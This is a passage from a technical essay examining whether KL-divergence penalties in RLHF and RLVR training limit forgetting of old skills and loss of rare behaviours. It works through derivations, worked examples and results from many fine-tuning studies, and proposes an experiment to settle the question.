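GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the run with the higher KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. When the Llama model learned IFEval, its KL was only 17% higher after SFT than after Self-SFT, but its drop was almost four times as large.

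Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52 (linear R² of 0.27). KL ranged from 0.4 to over 1,200, so a straight line may be the wrong shape, but taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation only to 0.62. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation with KL itself is 0.37, so much of the relation comes from the contrast between GRPO and SFT.

Some of the reversals are only about a point, which noise could easily produce. KL values from different target tasks are also hard to compare, because the prompts and answer lengths differ. But a universal limit would have to work despite these differences. GRPO took the Llama model to a KL of 70.6 on Countdown with no drop, while the same model lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU at a KL of 39.3. A limit of 50 would have stopped the GRPO run, which did no harm, but allowed the Self-SFT run.

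Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the SFT model further with a variant of GRPO, using right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They measured forward KL from the original model on prompts from the old tasks, which should predict forgetting better than KL on the new task. The reinforcement learning model had a larger KL than the SFT model but kept more of its old skills.

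They suggest that retention depends on the model's circuits, the sets of attention heads it uses for particular tasks. To find a circuit, they replaced heads' activations with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and searched for a small set of heads that controlled the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. The reinforcement learning model's circuit included about 68% of those heads, and the SFT model's included about 52%.

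This explanation is much less certain than the KL result. The SFT model's circuit contained 46% of all the heads, so a random set of that size would have included about 46% of the original circuit. The 52% overlap could therefore mean that SFT rearranged the circuit almost completely, or that the search gives unstable results. The researchers also searched for circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so preserving those heads may not explain why the model kept its common sense or its ability to follow instructions.

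*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the most regular pattern. The researchers used GRPO to train Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to be safe and helpful. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K at a range of learning rates, with and without low-rank adapters. Reward-model scores for safety and helpfulness fell as per-token KL rose. Most runs ended below 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at about 0.3 nats.

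A KL of 0.3 nats per token might therefore be a useful warning threshold for this kind of fine-tuning. Below it, KL predicts the loss less well, because larger models generally lost less. The starting policy also mattered. In 48 further fine-tuning settings, the researchers compared a Mistral model trained with GRPO against one trained with their own method, which favors policies whose reward stays high under any small later change. The second model kept a higher safety reward at similar KL.

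These curves again measure reward, but the same paper also reports benchmark scores, and a single run affected them differently. After GRPO training on GSM8K, the Mistral model improved from 48.4% to 55.5% on GSM8K and from 34.4% to 38.0% on IFEval. MMLU barely changed, while HumanEval fell from 32.3% to 24.4%. Lin and colleagues saw a similar split in RLHF, where common sense improved at first while translation was already getting worse. So even if benchmark losses do follow KL, each skill would need its own curve.

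### Why equal KL can mean different losses

The calculation behind the square-root law also shows what happens to a skill that the reward doesn't measure directly. Let s be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let ρ be the correlation between s and the reward among the starting policy's responses. Reweighting those responses by reward changes the model's accuracy by about

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]\approx\rho\,\sigma_s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

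where σ_s is the standard deviation of s. For a model that is right half the time, σ_s is 0.5. At a KL of 0.02 nats per response, its accuracy could rise by 10 points if ρ were 1, fall by 10 if ρ were −1, or stay the same if ρ were 0. KL limits the size of the change, but the reward decides its direction. Even the limit applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured.

Harmless changes of style also increase KL. Suppose the reference opens 1% of its answers with a certain polite phrase and the policy learns to use it every time. If nothing else changes, this adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL without making any answer worse. Suppose instead that the reference gives the right digit in a calculation with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, and training swaps the two. This adds only 1.8 nats, although the model then gets the question wrong nine times in ten.

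Large changes in length can require even less KL. If a model has a 1% chance of ending its response at each token, its responses average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average to 200, but the KL is only 0.0015 nats per token, or 0.31 nats for an average response. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' KL target for positive continuations was 10 nats.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on summarization and dialogue with DPO and a similar method called IPO. Response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect. Some DPO and IPO policies that won about as often as the researchers' own method wrote responses nearly twice as long as before training. This is evidence against relying on measured KL, although neither DPO nor IPO uses the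 RLHF penalty itself. Longer answers can directly lower scores such as F1.

Gui and colleagues also point out that KL is hard to estimate from a limited sample, and that training against a faulty estimate may exploit its errors. Estimates of forward KL are especially vulnerable to rare responses. If one response in 200 has a log-ratio of 1,000 nats, it adds 5 nats to the average, but about 61% of 100-response samples would contain no such response.

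Studies also measure different things under the name of KL:

| Study | Divergence measured | Where | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Reverse KL | Samples from RLHF training | Reward |
| Gao and colleagues | Reverse KL | RLHF with a simulated labeler | Gold reward |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Mainly forward KL | New task | Old benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Forward KL | 100 evaluation examples | Accuracy on other tasks |
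| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Forward KL | Old tasks | Old benchmarks |
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* | Per-token KL | Later fine-tuning | Safety and helpfulness reward |

Confusing per-token and sequence-level KL can produce large errors. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* derives its main setting from a limit on the KL of whole responses, but uses per-token values of 0.02 to 0.3 in the formula. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a total KL of 60 nats. The chosen setting worked well in experiments, but the formula supports it less than the paper suggests.

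Finally, the measured loss depends on how a benchmark presents its questions. On DROP, the largest InstructGPT model trained with plain PPO fell almost twice as far below GPT-3 when the prompt had no worked examples as when it did. Both tests used the same model, with the same KL on customer prompts, so no single value of KL could predict both losses.

### An experiment that would settle the question

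A good test would keep the model and learned reward fixed and vary other factors that might change the curve. It could use five values of β, including zero, with three algorithms and five random seeds per combination, for a total of 75 runs. Each combination needs several seeds because a single noisy run can reverse the apparent effect of β. Saving checkpoints throughout each run would give a range of KL values for every setting.

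At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure KL in both directions, per token and per response, on the training prompts and on the benchmark prompts. They would also test the model on translation, reading, mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, with and without worked examples. Human raters or a separate reward model would judge the responses.

The comparison should match runs on this independent measure of reward. Otherwise, a run could appear to preserve skills only because it learned little. Researchers could then fit a curve to two of the algorithms and check whether it predicts the third algorithm's benchmark losses. If it does, KL is useful as a general warning of those losses, at least for that model and reward. Repeating the test with other models would show how widely the curve applies.

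The same runs would show whether the penalty does more than early stopping. If benchmark scores fall by the same amount at the same KL and reward whatever the β, developers could drop the penalty and stop sooner. If a higher β preserves more of the model's skills at the same KL and reward, the penalty must also affect which changes training makes to the policy.

The benchmarks would have to be large to detect small losses. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 1.6 points, so a loss of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

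## Whether low KL on training prompts limits drift elsewhere

An RLHF run penalizes KL on its training prompts, but often only other prompts call for the skills at risk, such as translation. Low KL on a set of prompts limits how much scores on those prompts can change. A simple counterexample shows that this limit does not extend to other prompts, although the penalty may still reduce drift there in practice.

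### The limit on a single set of prompts

Give every response to a prompt x a score s between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)}.$$

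At 0.02 nats the bound is 0.1, so accuracy on that prompt can change by at most ten percentage points. This is close to the best possible bound, since a model that goes from 50% to 60% on a two-way question has a KL of 0.0201 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, so from there on it doesn't limit the change in accuracy. The related Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is only slightly more useful at 2 nats, where it allows a change of up to 93 percentage points.

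These figures are for the KL of a whole response. A 200-token answer reaches 2 nats at an average of 0.01 nats per token, and Ziegler and colleagues' targets were 6 and 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality therefore guarantees nothing for many RLHF runs, even on the training prompts. The inequality is more useful when the score depends only on a short final answer, because the KL between the two models' final answers is never larger than the KL between their whole responses and can be much smaller.

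Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use the same argument to prove a theorem they call "Forgetting is controlled by KL drift". Their bound is √(2KL), twice as large as it needs to be, so it stops being informative at 0.5 nats instead of 2. A bigger limitation for RLHF is that the theorem averages KL over the prompts in the benchmark used to measure forgetting, while an RLHF run measures KL only on its training prompts.

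The two averages are linked if some training prompts exercise the skill in question. Suppose a fraction w of them are translation requests like those in the benchmark. KL is never negative, so the average KL on translation requests is at most the overall average divided by w. If w is 1% and the overall average is 0.02 nats, the average KL on translation requests could be as high as 2 nats, and at that level the guarantee no longer limits drift. If w is zero, the training average doesn't limit the KL on translation requests.

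### One parameter and two kinds of prompt

Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, and every prompt has two possible answers that the reference policy gives equally often. Training changes the parameter, which raises the log-odds of the first answer by 0.1 on the training prompts and by 2 on all other prompts.

| | Training prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | 0.1 | 2 |
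| Probability of the first answer after training | 0.525 | 0.881 |
| Reverse KL, in nats | 0.00125 | 0.33 |
| Pinsker's bound on the change in score | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| Actual change in probability | 0.025 | 0.38 |

If the first answer is wrong on the other prompts, accuracy there falls from 50% to 12%. Pinsker's inequality holds in both columns, but the KL on the other prompts is about 260 times as large as on the training prompts. A developer who applied the bound from the training prompts to the other prompts would underestimate the change by a factor of 15.

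A heavier penalty would reduce the drift in this example, but it would also prevent almost all of the learning on the training prompts. Suppose the reward on those prompts is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The optimal change in log-odds there is 1/β, so a change of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10, which is at least a hundred times the values in common use. Keeping the change on the other prompts down to 0.1 would require β = 200, and the model would then give the rewarded answer only 50.1% of the time on the training prompts.

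A large model has billions of weights, but the same thing can happen. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL on a set of prompts is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. Chat prompts and translation prompts have different matrices. Some directions may hardly affect the chat answers but strongly affect the translations. The gradient of the penalty is βF_chat Δ, so it is close to zero along such a direction, however much damage the change does to translation.

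The reward's gradient also comes from the chat prompts and is small along that direction, so ordinary gradient descent would move the weights little along it. But Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so a weight with small, steady gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

A change that shifts log-odds equally on every prompt can produce very different KLs on different prompts. Suppose the reference policy answers chat prompts in English 99.9% of the time, and RLHF on those prompts suppresses the rare exceptions by raising the log-odds of English by 4 everywhere. The KL on chat prompts is only 0.0009 nats, so the penalty subtracts less than 0.00005 from the reward at a β of 0.05. Suppose also that the reference replies in English to 10% of requests to translate into French. The same shift raises this to 86%, a KL of 1.6 nats, but the penalty does not apply because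 these requests are not among the training prompts.

### What an average can hide

The average KL can also stay low when the policy changes a lot on a few training prompts. If 1 prompt in 100 has a KL of 2 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.02 nats. Two nats are enough to take accuracy on a prompt from 90% to 5%, so the model could lose nearly all of a skill that only those prompts require. Each update also penalizes drift only on the prompts in its batch, which often contains no examples of a rare kind of prompt. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 training prompts is missing from about 95% of batches of 512.

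Averaging over tokens can hide a change in the same way. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one plus or minus sign, which the reference gets wrong 1% of the time and the policy 90% of the time. If nothing else changes, the KL is 3.8 nats for the response but less than 0.008 nats per token. A penalty on the whole response still includes all 3.8 nats, but a developer who watches only the per-token average would see very little drift.

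RLVR seems to concentrate its changes on a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba had trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B solve competition mathematics problems, then compared their next-token distributions with the original model's at every position. The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, so a few extreme values could not dominate the results. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions. After SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, it was near zero at more than 98%. SFT changed many more positions.

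The few changed tokens accounted for the improvement in accuracy. When the team replaced a few of the trained model's tokens with the original model's, accuracy fell back to the original level. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions gradually recovered the gain. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model commits to an approach. DAPO also changed some tokens that the original model had been confident about.

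In this experiment the model gained a skill, and the team did not test whether a model could lose an old skill through changes to equally few tokens. But the result shows that two models can agree on almost every token and still differ greatly in accuracy, so a low average KL per token is weak evidence that a skill has survived.

### KL on different families of prompts

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured how much KL varies across kinds of prompts. They studied small models that developers had turned into reasoning models by GRPO, by SFT on written reasoning, or by distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's output. They estimated reverse KL on questions about recent events, on moral judgments, and on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The table gives the KL of whole responses in nats, with a range where they tried several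 system prompts. The first row compares an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version, and the others compare reasoning models with that instruction-tuned model.

| Model | Recent events | Moral judgments | Toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 8.6 to 9.5 | 16.9 to 23.4 |
| DeepScaleR (GRPO) | 8.5 | 19.3 to 22.6 | 324.9 to 345.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (distillation) | 12.3 | 26.6 to 31.8 | 330.1 to 357.4 |
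| s1.1 (SFT) | 294.3 | 409.6 to 430.4 | 465.2 to 474.2 |

DeepScaleR's KL was about 40 times as large on toxicity prompts as on questions about recent events. On recent events, it was closer to the instruction-tuned model than that model was to its pretrained version, but on toxicity prompts it was around 15 times as far from the instruction-tuned model as that model was from its pretrained version, or more. A developer who measured KL on only one of these types of prompts could badly misjudge it on the others.

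Response length probably explains part of the variation in KL, since reasoning models write long responses. Changes in the written reasoning also add to KL, even if the final answers stay the same. Reinforcement learning did not cause all of DeepScaleR's KL, because DeepScaleR appears to have started from the distilled model, whose KL values are similar. The table shows that KL varies widely between prompts, but it does not show that KL was low on the training prompts, because none of the three prompt families was the mathematics that DeepScaleR was trained on.

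The models with the largest KL tended to behave worst, but models with similar KL sometimes differed in harm. The GRPO model and the distilled model had nearly the same KL on toxicity prompts, yet with a neutral system prompt, the average toxicity score was 31.4% for GRPO models and 20.3% for distilled ones, compared with 17.7% for instruction-tuned models. This comparison is rough because the averages include models that are not in the table. Kini and colleagues also describe their KL analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

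RLHF studies usually report KL on samples from training rather than on unrelated prompts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tracks it on a single task during DPO training. KL on reference answers to an information-extraction task rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token, then levelled off while the model's margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing, from about 5 to 7. So KL on one task can stay flat while training is still changing the model. The paper describes the drift as mild but says it may be larger on other tasks. Even at 0.08 nats per token, a 25-token answer reaches 2 nats, the point at which Pinsker's bound becomes useless.

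There is also evidence that a KL penalty can limit drift on prompts where it isn't applied. Elcock and colleagues computed the penalty only on mathematics and programming solutions, yet a coefficient of 0.5 halved the average change on unrelated alignment tests. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which selects fine-tuning data to limit side effects, reports that stronger KL penalties were associated with lower KL on held-out prompts (rank correlations between about −0.90 and −0.95). Both results come from SFT. In the closest RLHF experiment, raising β to as much as 100 times its usual value did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores, so the penalty's indirect effect on other prompts may be too weak to prevent losses.

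Lower KL on held-out prompts does not always mean better performance, because a model can also move away from the reference by improving at a task. *SAFE-DRIFT* tests rehearsal, which mixes examples of the old task into the fine-tuning data. Raising the share of these examples from 10% to 20% increased held-out KL with all three data-selection methods. In another comparison, the method with the largest improvement on the old task did not have the lowest KL.

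### How KL on the new task can still predict forgetting

This is all consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that KL on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. Khan and colleagues report a similar pattern across several training methods. SFT and its variants led to high KL and a lot of forgetting, while GRPO and their own method led to low KL and little forgetting. Their method trains on responses saved from ten checkpoints of an earlier SFT run. Qwen2.5-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 80.5% to 42.7% after SFT, but only to 80.2% after GRPO and 79.2% after their method.

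They say in one place that they measured the KL in this analysis on new-task prompts, and in another that they measured it on evaluation prompts. If they used evaluation prompts, the pattern is close to what one would expect from their theorem and adds little support for using KL on the training prompts. The theorem cannot provide that support either, because it does not relate KL on the new task to KL on the benchmark.

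The one-parameter model shows how KL on the training prompts can correlate strongly with KL on other prompts without guaranteeing a limit on it. Suppose a researcher trains the model many times with different learning rates and stopping points. The change in log-odds on the other prompts is always 20 times the change on the training prompts, so every run falls on a single curve relating KL on the two sets. If a different training task made the ratio 2, the same training KL of 0.00125 nats would correspond to 0.005 nats on the other prompts instead of 0.33.

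Real models may behave similarly. Training on one task keeps changing many of the same shared features, so runs that drift further from the reference on the new task usually drift further on old tasks too. A different task, reward or algorithm can change how much drift on old tasks accompanies a given amount on the new one. This would explain why Chen and colleagues' GRPO run on arithmetic puzzles reached a high KL without forgetting, while other runs showed a lot of forgetting at a lower KL.

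Shenfeld and colleagues found that measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did, so the explanation cannot be simply that the weights move further in some runs. If shared weights are responsible, the direction of the change and the model's sensitivity to it must matter more than the distance. They do not yet know why a larger KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge, but they suggest interference between representations and limits on the model's capacity as possible causes.

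A KL penalty could also weaken the correlation between KL and forgetting that makes the penalty look useful. Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs had no KL penalty. Adding one favors changes that increase reward while adding little KL on the training prompts, but those changes won't necessarily have equally little effect on other prompts. A run that a penalty holds at 5 nats may therefore forget either more or less than an unpenalized run that ends at 5 nats.

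Results from Sullivan and Koller (2026) suggest that RLVR runs can drift in different directions when only the random seed changes. KL on the training prompts would not show this, because it measures how far a run has moved from the reference policy and not the direction. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using five seeds for each method. They then showed each trained model part of another seed's reasoning, without the question, and asked it to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with RLVR were worse at this than models trained with SFT, which suggests that each RLVR run had developed its own way of writing. The Qwen runs showed the opposite. The study measured how legible the reasoning was, not KL or the loss of other skills.

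## Whether reverse KL lets rare skills disappear

Even on the prompts where RLHF applies its KL penalty, the penalty can miss the loss of a skill, because reverse KL gives almost no weight to responses that the policy has stopped giving. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a policy that minimizes it may settle on one peak (mode) of the target distribution and ignore the others. They call forward KL "mass-covering" because it becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to something the target distribution contains. If these labels describe RLHF well, the standard penalty should protect a model's common behaviours but let rare ones disappear.

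### The cost of dropping a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in an unusual but valid way 1% of the time. Training then makes this answer rarer and raises the probability of every other response by the same factor.

| Probability after training | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
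| 0.000001 | 0.0100 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.0101 | Infinite |

As the behaviour's probability falls toward zero, reverse KL levels off at about 0.010 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty for losing the behaviour completely is therefore only 0.0005 in reward. Forward KL keeps growing, by about 0.046 nats each time the probability falls by another factor of 100.

Removing a rare response adds little to the KL penalty, but it also has little effect on the average reward. If a response has a probability of 0.01 and its reward is lower than the others' by Δ, removing it raises the average reward by 0.01Δ and adds about 0.01β to the penalty. Removing it is better than leaving the policy unchanged only if Δ is larger than about β. The threshold is nearly the same for a response with a probability of 0.001, so the exact penalty does not put rare behaviours at a particular disadvantage.

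### Why the penalty seldom restores it

Rarity matters more when training code has to estimate the penalty from samples. If a run samples eight responses each time it visits a prompt, a behaviour with a probability of 0.01 will appear about once in 13 visits, and one with a probability of 0.0001 about once in 1,250. A run that goes through its prompts two or three times will probably never sample the rarer behaviour on that prompt.

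When the behaviour is missing from a group of samples, the penalty does almost nothing to restore it. In the example, every other response has the same log-ratio, log(0.9999/0.99), or 0.00995, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero for all of them.

The exact gradient is weak too. Suppose the behaviour has its own logit, and write p for its probability under the reference and q for its probability under the policy. Reverse and forward KL push the logit back up in proportion to

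$$q(1-q)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad p-q.$$

When p is 0.01 and q is 0.0001, the push from forward KL is about 21 times as strong as the push from reverse KL (0.0099 versus 0.00046). When q drops to 0.000001, it is more than 1,000 times as strong.

The reward's gradient with respect to this logit contains the same factor q(1 − q), so it also shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare. Reward and penalty still balance at the right point. But sampling noise, or an update to weights that many behaviours share, can move the policy past that point, and reverse KL then brings it back very slowly.

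*ARMOR* (2026), which looks at long reinforcement learning runs, similarly criticizes reverse KL for penalizing unlikely samples but not the absence of valid responses that the reference would give. The paper also tracks forward KL during training to see whether the policy still covers the reference's responses. A developer can do this by saving responses from the reference before training. Of 500 saved responses to the prompt in the example, about five would show the unusual behaviour. GRPO's usual estimator has the average gradient of forward KL, but it can't replace the saved responses because it uses the policy's samples.

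Ordinary benchmarks can miss the loss because many score only one answer per question. Suppose the unusual response is the model's only correct answer to a hard question. When its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, accuracy on a single answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, too small a drop to notice. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 47% to 0.6%.

### What the optimal policy keeps

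*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the exact optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty does too. The paper's conclusion that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse is too strong, because a nonzero probability can still be far too small to matter.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is again the difference in reward. With β at 0.01, a difference of 0.05 changes the odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The next table applies this to the behaviour with a probability of 0.01, assuming its reward is 0.05 lower than every other response's. The last column uses the optimum under a forward-KL penalty, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

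| β | Probability at the reverse-KL optimum | Probability at the forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0061 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01 | 0.000068 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0002 |

At β = 0.1, the direction of the penalty hardly matters. At β = 0.01, the behaviour becomes about 147 times rarer with reverse KL and six times rarer with forward KL. If the behaviour earned the same reward as the others, it would keep its probability of 0.01 in every cell. Small coefficients and small reward differences cause much of the loss that people blame on reverse KL, though the direction affects how quickly the behaviour disappears as β shrinks.

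GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, come from a situation that doesn't apply to language models. When a single bell curve has to approximate a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible model can represent both peaks, so minimizing either divergence can reproduce the target. The result then depends on whether the target has several peaks. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by more than 10⁴³, so the target has only one peak in practice.

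They also show how β determines whether the policy favors a common response or a better but rarer one. In one simulation, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, while the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favored the common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

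*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policies under reverse and forward KL both keep the reference's proportions among the correct answers, and also among the wrong ones. They differ only in the total probability of a correct answer. If the reference is right half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is right 99.995% of the time with reverse KL and 95.2% with forward KL, so the extra coverage from forward KL consists entirely of wrong answers.

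Real runs can still collapse when all the good answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several seeds and KL coefficients, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

They present collapse as the result of solving the stated problem correctly, but that can't be the whole explanation. Both answers have the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them, which favor 1. The runs that ended on 2 must have collapsed for another reason, probably chance. If 2 appears more often than expected in early batches, training reinforces it more, and it becomes even more common.

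Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward and leaves the penalty alone. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one that the reference finds most likely, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The bonus exactly offsets the reference's preference, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. If z has a probability of 0.5 and another good answer has 0.01, the second needs a bonus of only 0.039 at β = 0.01. Many runs with MARA learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often, and MARA helped with both directions of KL, which supports the claim that the target matters more than the direction. But making good answers equally likely is a different goal from retention, because it moves the policy away from the reference's proportions.

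*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reward term. Maximizing the average reward concentrates the policy on a few outcomes, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. The penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how closely the policy follows the reference.

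### The simulation with bell curves

Experiments usually show that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning, though the labels seem to predict the opposite. On what Lambert calls the naive reading, SFT should cover everything because it minimizes forward KL from its training data to the policy, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning should narrow because it minimizes reverse KL to the optimal policy.

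Chen and colleagues used a small simulation to explain why. In their target distribution, an old peak with 75% of the probability represented existing skills, and a new peak with 25% represented the new task. They measured how much of each peak's area the policy covered, and compared how much coverage of the old peak was lost by the time coverage of the new one had risen by 0.9.

| Starting policy | Loss on the old peak with forward KL | Loss on the old peak with reverse KL |
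|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, over the old peak | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two bell curves, one near the old peak and one to the side of the new peak | 0.12 | Little |

A policy with one curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Forward KL stretches the curve and keeps slightly more of the old peak, as the labels predict. A policy with two curves can move one to the new peak and leave the other in place. This happened with reverse KL, but forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new peak. Lowering the learning rate for forward KL to the one used for reverse KL did not help, because the policy then failed to learn the new peak.

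The simulation assumes that the policy already has a separate curve for the new task, close enough to move into place. Each curve has its own mean and width, and the two share only the parameter that divides probability between them. In a neural network, skills share most of their weights, so changing one is much more likely to disturb another. The forward-KL runs also drew data only from the new peak, like SFT with no examples of old tasks.

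*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) takes as its target a two-peak mixture that already contains the old skills, and works out what reward would make that mixture the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The reward has to be positive for outputs that the reference gives less often than the mixture does, and negative for those it gives more often. An ordinary reward model scores how good a response is, not how often the reference gives it, so RLHF would not normally have this target.

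The simulation also doesn't test the direction of the penalty, because it varies the direction of KL to the training target, whereas the penalty measures KL to the reference. Forward KL makes a policy cover whichever distribution supplies the samples. It therefore protects old skills when the samples are responses from the reference, but can draw probability away from those skills when the samples are new-task data.

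### Diversity and repeated attempts

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). In newer models, the size of the drop in diversity depends partly on how researchers measure it.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. After GRPO, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96. MARA raised it to 4.62 with forward KL and 4.14 with reverse KL, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference between them could be noise. This RLHF run reduced variety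 much less than the 1-or-2 task did.

The clearest comparison of penalties comes from RLVR. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries on the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, Spider (a different set of SQL questions) and six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in the stated number of attempts.

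| Penalty during SQL training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the training task, GRPO without a penalty raised single-attempt accuracy by 16 points but lowered success over 16 attempts by seven points. Forward and reverse KL penalties each recovered about half of that loss, with almost identical scores. The direction mattered on the other tests, where reverse KL did no better than no penalty on Spider and worse in mathematics. Forward KL kept mathematics at its original level.

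Li and colleagues blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but their comparison changed more than the direction of the KL. They applied forward KL only to prompts that the original model answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, using correct responses saved from that model. They trained for reward only on the harder prompts, with no KL penalty. The forward-KL method therefore amounted to SFT on the original model's correct answers, mixed with reinforcement learning on harder prompts. A reverse-KL penalty limited to the same easy prompts would have been a fairer comparison. They also set the reverse-KL coefficient to 0.01 because values above 0.02 slowed learning on Bird, so it is unclear whether a stronger penalty would have protected mathematics.

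They also report that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems that the original model had solved within eight attempts. Some of that shortfall is luck, because a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 66% chance of solving it in another eight attempts, even without further training.

Training on mathematics instead of SQL gave mixed results. Llama's average success over repeated attempts fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with no penalty, 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with no penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce success over many attempts, even with a reverse-KL penalty.

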